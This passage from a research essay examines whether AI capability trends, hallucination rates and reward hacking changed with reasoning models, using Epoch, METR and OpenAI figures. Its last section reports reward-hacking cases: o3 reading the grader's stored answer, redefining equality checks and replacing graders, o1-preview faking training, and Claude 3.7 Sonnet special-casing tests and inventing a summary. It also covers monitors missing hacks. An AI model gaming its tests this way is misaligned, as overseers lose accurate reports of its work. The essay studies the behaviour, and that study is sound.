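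Some hindsight also remains after cross-validation. Epoch included the split by type among its eight candidates because it already knew, in 2026, that reasoning models had arrived and done well. Nobody fitting curves in the summer of 2024 would have had a reason to include it.

### Reconciling April with September

In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record among reasoning models had risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 points a year among other models. These trends may explain why a search for a break finds a date before the release of o1-preview. On the day OpenAI released that model, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. Extended backward, the lines close that gap at almost 8 points a year and cross in February 2024. Epoch's earlier method fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not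 represent a jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, such a fit would have to steepen months too early. An estimated break in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a real change in September.

The first reasoning models did not stand out much at first. In mid-September 2024, Epoch's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored within it at 136.6. The full o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the range's upper end of about 139 at the time.

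The index can also help test whether the change depended on reasoning training or only on release date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 as a model that answers without long reasoning, and it scored 137.5. The non-reasoning line, extended by seven weeks, gives 136.4 for that date, and the reasoning line gives 145.6. Both fits exclude GPT-4.1 because it set no record. A score close to the non-reasoning line is the expected result if reasoning training caused the break, but one model is not much evidence.

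An industry-wide record can also hide when each company's trend changed. nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that it appeared in the overall record because OpenAI's models held that record for much of the following period. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Epoch's scores show the same change, with Anthropic's models gaining about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

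According to nostalgebraist, this later break may be the same speedup from large-scale reasoning RL, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Another common explanation is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, months before its slope changed. Because a company's first reasoning model and the change in its capability trend can be months apart, an analyst who pools companies and picks one date for all of them will obscure the timing of both events.

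Even in data from a single company, a jump can be hard to tell from a change in slope. METR published a graph of Anthropic's internal capability index and argued that a jump alone does not explain the recent rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well.

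### Scales without a natural unit

All these results assume that a point on the index means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. Epoch derives a model's capability from its benchmark scores with the formula

expected score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With *α* set to 1, a score of 50% puts a model level with the benchmark, 27% puts it one unit below and 88% puts it two units above. Those distances come from the curve that Epoch chose. Scores on the tests establish that one model is ahead of another but not by how many units, and a slope is a statement about units.

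The essay also gives a reason to doubt the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. If the index came to weigh those skills more heavily, the scores of models good at them would rise faster even if their overall progress had not changed. The essay reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which is what such a shift would produce.

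METR's task collection similarly combines two kinds of task. The easiest are single software actions, and the longer ones require many actions in a row. If a long task takes 20 steps that must all succeed, raising a model's reliability on each step from 85% to 90% lifts its success rate on the whole task from 4% to 12%, and raising it to 95% lifts the success rate to 36%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like acceleration once models reached the longer tasks. The trend in METR's scores does change slope near the point where models move from single actions to longer tasks.

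If the tests underlying both measures change at about the same point, their agreement on 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems. WeirdML shows no break, which fits this account because it is a single benchmark that did not change over the period. But Epoch's explanation, that developers were not training for such tasks, would also account for this, and the essay describes its own case as far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might separate models of different ability more sharply, and the formula might adjust for that correctly.

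The choice of tasks matters in other cases. Epoch's and Anthropic's indices show different recent trends. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks and that mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's.

Some of the evidence for a break does not depend on the units of the scale. Stretching or squeezing a scale can straighten a bent trend line, but it cannot change the order of the models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best new non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. o1 would stay ahead under any such rescaling, though a different choice of benchmarks could change the order. The gap between two kinds of model released at the same time is therefore firmer evidence of a break than a doubling of the slope.

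### A possible second break in 2026

The newest candidate for a break concerns pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the two values would be 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be 1.04.

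OpenAI published losses for 13 models on the same private body of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, though the second line covers well under a year.

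The steep stretch could instead be a temporary catch-up, which nine months of data cannot rule out. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together, starting with a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep stretch should end. Other figures from OpenAI are consistent with this explanation. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop is about as large as the fitted line's whole fall from 2022 to early 2026, so the loss probably changed little for most of the time between GPT-4 and the break.

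Reasoning RL cannot have lowered these losses directly, because pretraining loss does not depend on the later RL stage (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Loss and capability scores can therefore move separately. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while the ECI and METR's own index had not. METR tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

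Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress does not show up in the loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the overall record (95% interval 35% to 75%). It is unknown whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

Researchers cannot simply pool different companies' losses to get a longer series. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve too, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

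A second break would make changes in behavior harder to analyze statistically. Fitting separate lines to the periods before reasoning RL, between the two breaks, and after February 2026 would take six parameters, leaving two degrees of freedom in a series of eight releases. A change in behavior between early 2024 and late 2026 could also come from better pretraining instead of reasoning RL.

### From capability to behavior

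The break in capability makes it likely that late-2024 training changed some models more than a new release usually does, which is a reason to look for a break in behavior too. Some behaviors may also depend on capability. A model has to be fairly good at programming to work out how a test grades its code, so faster progress in programming could lead to more successful cheating even if the model is no more inclined to cheat. A later section therefore compares models at equal capability as well as by date.

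But a capability break does not determine whether a behavior gets better or worse. A stronger model may make fewer false statements because it knows more facts, or it may make more false statements because it attempts more questions. On SimpleQA, o1, which was on the new capability trend, gave fewer false answers than GPT-4o, which was on the old one.

The capability results are also a better reason to expect a change in reward hacking than in hallucination. Epoch found the acceleration in mathematics and programming, where checkable rewards apply most directly. Those subjects include the programming tasks on which models reward hack, but mostly exclude recall of obscure facts. Even in programming, however, WeirdML showed no break.

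Steady capability would not have ruled out a change in behavior either. The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that behavior can change with what the training rewards, even with the same amount of RL compute. A developer can therefore change how often a model answers "I don't know" while its mathematics scores stay on trend.

Breaks in behavioral trends have to be tested in the same way, usually with less data. Epoch's latest trend lines are fitted to 23 record-setting models from several companies, and their exact form is still disputed. In a series of eight error rates with noise of 8 points, the test would usually miss a true jump of 20 points. A report of "no significant break" in such a series would be weak evidence that nothing changed, and the estimated jump and its margin of error would be more informative than whether the break was significant.

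## Whether reported hallucination rose with reasoning models

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions on PersonQA, the company's own test of facts about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted dozens of headlines about OpenAI's new models hallucinating far more than its old ones, and doubted that the result deserved so many. Since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, comparing them can't show whether hallucination rose when reasoning RL was introduced. That requires results for GPT-4o, which predates reasoning RL.

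### OpenAI's results in order

OpenAI used two tests for most of this period. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if it hedges. PersonQA is private, and as far as Willison could tell, OpenAI had shared only a brief description of it.

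Most figures in the table below come from the system card OpenAI published with each model. Those for GPT-4o and o1-preview come from the December 2024 card for o1. OpenAI (2025) gave only a PersonQA result in the GPT-4.5 card, so that model's SimpleQA figures come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has no PersonQA results.

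| Model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA: correct / false | PersonQA: correct / false | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 38% / 61% | 50% / 30% | o1 card, December 2024 |
| o1-preview | yes | 42% / 44% | 55% / 23% | o1 card, December 2024 |
| o1 | yes | 47% / 44% | 55% / 20% | o1 card, December 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 63% / 37% | 78% / 19% | announcement and GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 |
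| o3 | yes | 49% / 51% | 59% / 33% | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 |
| o4-mini | yes | 20% / 79% | 36% / 48% | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 |
| GPT-5, thinking version | yes | 55% / 40% | none | GPT-5 card, August 2025 |
| GPT-5, fast version | no | 46% / 47% | none | GPT-5 card, August 2025 |

The SimpleQA figures are shares of all questions, since those for GPT-4o match the counts by Wei and colleagues. In its later system card for the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI defined the hallucination rate on both tests as the rate of incorrect answers. The PersonQA figures are therefore probably shares of all questions too, with abstentions making up the rest.

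Hallucination rates fell when reasoning models arrived. The first section described the fall on SimpleQA. On PersonQA, the rate fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 23% for o1-preview and 20% for o1. Rates rose with o3, seven months after o1-preview. Between those two releases, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning RL and gave fewer false answers than o3 on both tests. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model, so its size may explain that result.

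A level shift in September 2024 would therefore be downward, the opposite of what people suspected. If reasoning RL caused o3's errors, it is unclear why o1 did not show the same effect. The amount of training might explain the difference, since o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. The break equation can't settle the question, because OpenAI published these results for only one full-sized model from before the break, and estimating the earlier slope takes at least two.

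The smaller models followed a similar pattern on PersonQA but not on SimpleQA. On PersonQA, GPT-4o-mini had a hallucination rate of 52%, o1-mini 27%, o3-mini 15% and o4-mini 48%. On SimpleQA, their rates were 90%, 60%, 80% and 79%, respectively. The rise therefore came with o3-mini in January 2025 on SimpleQA, but with o4-mini in April 2025 on PersonQA.

SimpleQA also puts the older models at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong, and for most of the collection all four were versions of GPT-4. A new model with the same knowledge would look somewhat better because nobody had selected the questions for its mistakes. Claude models also scored low, so the questions are hard in general, but those scores don't show how large this advantage is. Some of the fall from 61% to 44% may come from this selection.

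In the September 2024 card for o1-preview, OpenAI mentioned anecdotal feedback from users that o1-preview and o1-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which conflicted with the test results. On a test that asked for people's birthdays, the share of wrong guesses fell from 45% for GPT-4o to 32% for o1-preview. When the models wrote freely about a subject, such as a person's life, the average number of false statements fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78. OpenAI dropped both tests from the December card.

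Users may have been asking for things that the tests did not cover. OpenAI used a monitoring model to check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses, along with the reasoning behind them. It flagged 0.38% as answers that o1-preview apparently knew were false. In most of these, the user had asked for articles, websites or books, and o1-preview invented plausible references. The rate was lower for o1, also a reasoning model, at 0.04%. OpenAI did not report a rate for GPT-4o, so these figures do not show whether o1-preview was worse than its predecessor.

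One result got worse with the first reasoning model. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is that the text does not contain enough information. GPT-4o got 97% of these right and o1-preview only 63%, because it was much less likely to choose "unknown". The drop looks temporary, since less than three months later the full o1 scored 96%, and o3 scored 94%. On SimpleQA, o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o, so the training had not made it less likely to withhold an answer in general.

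### Why o3's rate was higher

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more correct claims and more false ones. It called the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said understanding the cause would take more research.

The PersonQA figures fit this description. In the April 2025 card, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, so it attempted 63%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% incorrectly, so it attempted 92%. The increase of 29 percentage points consists of 12 points of correct answers and 17 points of incorrect ones. If the two models did equally well on the questions o1 attempted, o3 got about 41% of the additional questions right, while o1 got 75% of its attempted questions right.

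Whether the change made o3 worse depends on how much harm a false answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a false answer, with *p* chosen to suit the use. On PersonQA, o3 then scores 59 − 33*p* and o1 scores 47 − 16*p*, so o3 does better when *p* is below about 0.7 and o1 does better when it is above. On SimpleQA the threshold is about 0.3. Someone looking for a name to check elsewhere might therefore prefer o3, but someone who will repeat the answer without checking it should prefer o1.

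This explanation describes what o3 did but not why it began to answer more questions. Checkable rewards favor guessing, but the first reasoning models, which OpenAI also trained by large-scale RL, abstained more than their predecessors. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o left 1% of questions unanswered and o1-preview left 9%. Similarly, o1-mini skipped far more questions than GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer.

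Either the incentive to guess was therefore too weak to dominate in o1, or something else in its training counteracted it. o3 differed from o1 in the amount of RL and in its training with tools, and probably in other ways that OpenAI has not described. Finding the cause requires matched comparisons, which a later section covers.

### What counts as hallucinating less

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most tests give credit only for correct answers, which motivates developers to build models that guess. Checkable rewards create the same incentive. OpenAI proposes that the main tests developers compete on should penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, because adding a few tests of honesty would have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing.

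This account better explains why hallucination persists than why there would be a break in the trend. Accuracy-only tests were common both before and after September 2024. The other half of the account is that during pretraining a model can learn regular patterns such as spelling, but cannot work out arbitrary facts that appear only rarely in the text. That problem also affected both periods.

OpenAI illustrates the effect of abstention with two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, the small thinking version of GPT-5, abstained on 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The hallucination rate fell by 49 points and accuracy by only 2, so the newer model would probably have answered most of the skipped questions wrongly. Among the questions each model attempted, the share answered wrongly fell from 76% to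 54%.

The full-sized models changed much less. In the GPT-5 card, the SimpleQA hallucination rate was 46% for o3 and 40% for the thinking version of GPT-5. Most of this drop came from abstention, which rose by about 5 points, while correct answers rose by only 1 point.

How often a model abstains also depends on factors other than reasoning RL. Wei and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that had no reasoning RL, and it skipped 75% of the SimpleQA questions, got 5% right and got 20% wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same year, skipped hardly any and got 90% wrong. This 70-point gap in hallucination rates between two companies' small models is larger than the gap between any two OpenAI models in the table above.

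The denominator can change which of two models looks worse. The next table gives the PersonQA results three ways. The last column is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which shows how often it guessed when it did not know.

| Model | Share of all questions | Share of attempted questions | Share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 38% | 60% |
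| o1-preview | 23% | 29% | 51% |
| o1, December 2024 card | 20% | 27% | 44% |
| o1, April 2025 card | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | 19% | 20% | 86% |
| o3 | 33% | 36% | 80% |

Hallucination rose from o1 to o3 in every column, so the choice of denominator does not explain the rise. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 depends much more on the measure, with o3 slightly worse by the first, slightly better by the second and much worse by the third. GPT-4.5 was the most reliable of these models when it answered, but also the most likely to guess when it lacked the right answer. Because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning RL, o3's tendency to guess is not peculiar to reasoning models.

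On the first two measures, reported hallucination fell from GPT-4o to o1, then rose with o3 to near GPT-4o's level. The apparent effect of reasoning RL therefore depends on where a chart starts. A chart that starts with o1 shows only a sharp worsening, while one that starts with GPT-4o also shows the earlier improvement that o3 largely undid.

### Different figures for the same model

OpenAI has published two PersonQA hallucination rates for o1. The December 2024 card gives 20%, which the February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 repeats, and the April 2025 card gives 16%. According to a note in the April card, figures for models already in use, including o1, come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures at launch. OpenAI does not identify the o1 version by date or name, but the 16% rate evidently comes from a later version than the 20% rate.

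The later version of o1 seems to have given fewer false answers because it was more cautious, not because it knew more. False answers fell from 20% to 16%, but correct answers also fell, from 55% to 47%, and the share of questions it skipped rose from 25% to 37%. Among the questions it attempted, the error rate hardly changed. The share of false answers rose by 17 points from the later o1 to o3, and by 13 points from the original o1 to o3.

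The conflicting figures for GPT-4o probably come from a labeling mistake. The December 2024 card gives GPT-4o a PersonQA hallucination rate of 30% and an accuracy of 50%. The GPT-4.5 card gives it 52% and 28%, the same figures the December card gives for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The mix-up may have started in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI (2025) labeled a column of these results GPT-4o-mini but called the model GPT-4o in the text. The GPT-4.5 card also compares the new model with o1-mini, which appears in the o3-mini card's table but not in its own, so the passage seems to have been copied from the o3-mini card.

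The 30% figure for GPT-4o is much more likely to be right. OpenAI described the GPT-4o in the GPT-4.5 card as its most recent public update, so the model may really have got worse, but the update would have had to cut accuracy by 22 points and happen to match the small model's figures on both measures. o3 looks slightly worse than GPT-4o if GPT-4o's rate is 30%, but would look much better if it were 52%.

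GPT-4o's SimpleQA hallucination rate has a smaller discrepancy. The GPT-4.5 announcement reports 61.8%, while Wei and colleagues counted 60.8% incorrect and 1.0% not attempted. Both sources report 38.2% correct, so the announcement seems to count unanswered questions as errors.

Later cards changed some figures by much more:

| Model and test | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 61% (September 2024) | 52% (August 2025) |
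| o3, SimpleQA | 51% (April 2025) | 46% (August 2025) |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 79% (April 2025) | 75% (August 2025) |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 48% (April 2025) | 36% (August 2025) |

Chance does not explain the larger SimpleQA changes. With 4,326 questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent results near 50% is about 1 point. OpenAI attributes the changes to testing newer versions of the models, though a change in the grading model could have a similar effect. Rates can also move the other way. OpenAI's cards give o1-preview a SimpleQA rate of 44%, but Wei and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported 48% seven weeks after the first card.

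These changes are as large as some of the differences between models that people read as trends. On SimpleQA, the rise from o1 to o3 was 7 points, and the fall from o3 to GPT-5 was 6 points in the August card, or 11 points using o3's original rate. An analyst who combines launch figures for old models with current figures for new ones will therefore mix changes between models with changes within them. Figures from a single card avoid this problem, although they may describe an older model as it was long after launch.

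### Longer answers

SimpleQA and PersonQA test short factual answers, and Wei and colleagues left open whether results on short questions carry over to long answers. The GPT-5 card includes tests of longer answers from models with and without long reasoning. Two of these tests use public prompt sets. LongFact prompts call for detailed accounts of concepts or objects, and FActScore prompts call for biographies. o3 graded the responses by listing the factual claims in each and checking them on the web. OpenAI also had a model with web access check responses to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

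The long-answer results without web access come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and the results for ChatGPT conversations come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The first row of the table shows false answers as a share of questions, and the other rows show false claims as a share of all claims.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, thinking version |
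|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no web access | 52% | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| LongFact, concepts, no web access | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects, no web access | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies, no web access | 5.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with web access | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |

o3 did better than GPT-4o on short questions, about the same in ordinary conversations with web access, and far worse when it wrote long answers from memory. Nearly a quarter of the claims in its biographies were false, more than four times GPT-4o's share. This is the clearest evidence in OpenAI's figures that a reasoning model hallucinated more than its predecessor without reasoning RL. The measure is a share of claims, so writing more claims would not by itself raise it, but including less certain ones would. The thinking version of GPT-5 was close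 to GPT-4o on LongFact and did better than GPT-4o on the biographies.

These results still don't show that the problem began with reasoning RL, because OpenAI left o1 out of the comparison. The nearest substitute is the free-writing test from September 2024, in which o1-preview made about as many false statements as GPT-4o. The grading is also imperfect. In the conversation test, people agreed with the grading model about 75% of the time, though OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. An imperfect grader is still unlikely to produce a fourfold difference unless it grades the models very differently, and having o3 check its own claims would, if anything, tend to favor o3.

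Both PersonQA and the biography test are about people, and o3 did poorly on both. When o3 could look facts up on the web, its share of false claims was no higher than GPT-4o's. The difference users saw between the two models may therefore have depended on whether search was on.

### The record to late 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI was publicizing a different measure, an internal hallucination test on which it reported rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of the announcement to show that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then restored the original ones by the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, test software and run. At such low rates, a few points can noticeably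 change the comparison between models. Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower than Sol's in the original figures and almost four-fifths lower in the temporary ones.

The test is hard to assess. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details and omits the number of test items. Without the questions or the number of items, comparing Astra's 4.2% with o3's 33% on PersonQA makes no sense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that readers should generally not compare its safety benchmark scores directly with those in previous cards, because datasets and graders change.

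Anthropic's models show the same tradeoff between answering and abstaining. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access, giving more correct answers and more false ones. Its net score was slightly lower, much as o3's was on PersonQA with a 1-point penalty per error. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. So false answers can increase from one model to the next without a change in training method as large as the one in 2024.

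An independent test, AA-Omniscience, measures accuracy separately from the tendency to guess. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the test for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. The hallucination ranking uses the third kind of denominator described above, which counts how often a model answers incorrectly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. AA-Omniscience is newer than o1 and o3, so it can add to the history only if older models are run on it.

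None of these tests was used unchanged on models from GPT-4o to those of late 2026. SimpleQA comes closest, with OpenAI's results covering September 2024 to August 2025, but the model versions behind the names changed even in that year. Google derived a different test, SimpleQA Verified, from it. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. GPT-4o answered 38% of the original correctly, but the questions differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain. PersonQA's published results cover only December 2024 to August 2025, and outsiders cannot run the test. SimpleQA's questions are public, so researchers could rerun it on both old and new models while the old ones remain available.

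## Whether reward hacking was new in reasoning models

Researchers had tested at least one large language model for factual accuracy before o1-preview came out, which gives a baseline for hallucination, but there is very little evidence on reward hacking from that period. Most published cases involve models released between September 2024 and mid-2025, nearly all of them reasoning models. Reasoning training may have produced the behavior, but in the same months people also began giving models more chances to cheat and checking for it more closely.

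### Cases up to mid-2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally special-cased tests, meaning it wrote code that returned the exact values the tests expected instead of solving the general problem. It sometimes edited the tests to match its code's output. Anthropic reported that the model typically resorted to special cases after several general solutions had failed, particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements. It often labeled the special cases in code comments. Anthropic made the behavior much less common before release, but the model's system card gives no rate for it.

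The spring 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a fine-tuning script. The model made the script seven times faster, but its further changes failed some tests of the script's calculations, so the model wrote the expected values into the code. METR gave o1-preview a similar task. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a finished reference model and add random noise so that it would look as if training had taken place.

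METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes cases in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with its grading. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer that it had already computed. o3's program searched the running grader for that answer and returned it, and also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. In another, o3 redefined the equality check so that any comparison with its output returned true. In a third, it replaced the grader of a programming contest with a version that always reported success.

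Telling o3 not to cheat hardly reduced its reward hacking. METR took a task about speeding up a fine-tuning script, added one of four instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned a hack in most runs with each of three instructions: to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, and not to reward hack. The fourth presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

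*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that more specific instructions worked better. Prompts that named a particular exploit and forbade it reduced hacking in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. These prompts nearly eliminated hacking in a task about recording sales but reduced it much less in programming tasks. Users rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

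### One model with two rates

METR tested o3 on HCAST, a set of general software and autonomy tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. These figures are for a pre-release version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

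METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools.

Part of the gap may come from how METR looked for hacks. On RE-Bench, researchers checked runs with suspiciously high scores, found hacks in three groups of tasks and then inspected every run in those groups. That turned up many failed attempts at hacking, which a check for high scores would miss. HCAST caps its scores, so a hack doesn't stand out by its score, and METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs and reviewed only those by hand.

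METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The methods together found five hacks. The monitoring model missed one and the check for high scores missed two, so the monitor caught two of the three hacks that the score check found. If it caught the same proportion of o3's hacks on HCAST, the true rate there would be about 1% and the gap would shrink from 43-fold to about 29-fold. Three hacks are far too few for a reliable correction, but METR thinks it may have missed many hacks.

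A change of test suite can therefore create an apparent trend even when the models' behavior stays the same. Suppose a developer releases four models that all behave exactly like o3, while an evaluator raises RE-Bench's share of the test runs from zero to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. The measured reward hacking rates would be 0.7%, 3.6%, 15% and 30%, and a line fitted to them would rise by 10 percentage points per release.

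METR's published figures for o3 could mislead a reader in this way. Before o3's release, METR reported attempted hacks in 1% to 2% of runs on the two suites combined. If the separate rates of 30% on RE-Bench and 0.7% on the other suite applied to those runs, only about 1% to 4% of them were on RE-Bench. A reader who compared the combined figure with the later RE-Bench figure would see an apparent rise of at least fifteenfold in the same model.

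The counts also depend on what METR decided to call a hack. On one programming task, models often wrongly assumed that they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts, though it was unsure whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. It left out another task in which models used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

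### Missing opportunity

The measured rate of reward hacking depends on how often a model has the opportunity to hack, whether it has the skill, how inclined it is to hack and whether anyone notices. Suppose two models each carry out 30% of the hacks they are able to, and evaluators notice them all. The first, a chat model, can reach its grader in 1% of tests and has the skill to exploit it in 10% of those, so its measured rate is 0.03%. The second, an agent, can reach its grader in 50% of tests and has the skill to exploit it in 80% of those, so its measured rate is 12%. The agent's rate is 400 times the chat model's, even though the two are equally inclined to hack.

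Earlier chat models mostly had no opportunity to tamper with their tests. A model that answers a multiple-choice question, or writes a function for someone else to test, can't edit the test or read the scoring code. NIST, the US standards agency, considers task loopholes a particularly acute problem in evaluations of agents. A recorded reward hacking rate of zero for older chat models, or the lack of any record, is weak evidence of what they would have done with an agent's access to files.

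How often Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacked depended heavily on the task. Classifiers that scanned its reasoning found no reward hacking in 9,833 conversations on varied prompts, which would normally put the true rate below about 0.03%, but only for prompts like those. In agentic programming, the model special-cased tests often enough that Anthropic published advice to customers on preventing it. Anthropic first noticed some of this special-casing through the same kind of scan. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use.

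Lack of skill can also hide an inclination to hack. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many of the hacks of 2024 and 2025 would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. But weaker models fail at more tasks, and several of the documented hacks came after repeated failure, so an older model would have had more reason to look for a shortcut.

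Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to remove both obstacles by building eight settings in which every model has an opportunity to hack and most of the exploits are easy. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one test for a programming problem requires a wrong answer, so no correct solution passes every test. A third measures whether a customer-service model withholds its feedback link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones.

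In some settings, a model still needed skill to reach a point where it could hack. The data-entry setting requires a model to work through files from a command line, and some models without reasoning RL made too little progress to get that chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got far enough to find that one of the articles it had to summarize was missing. It read the grading script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary.

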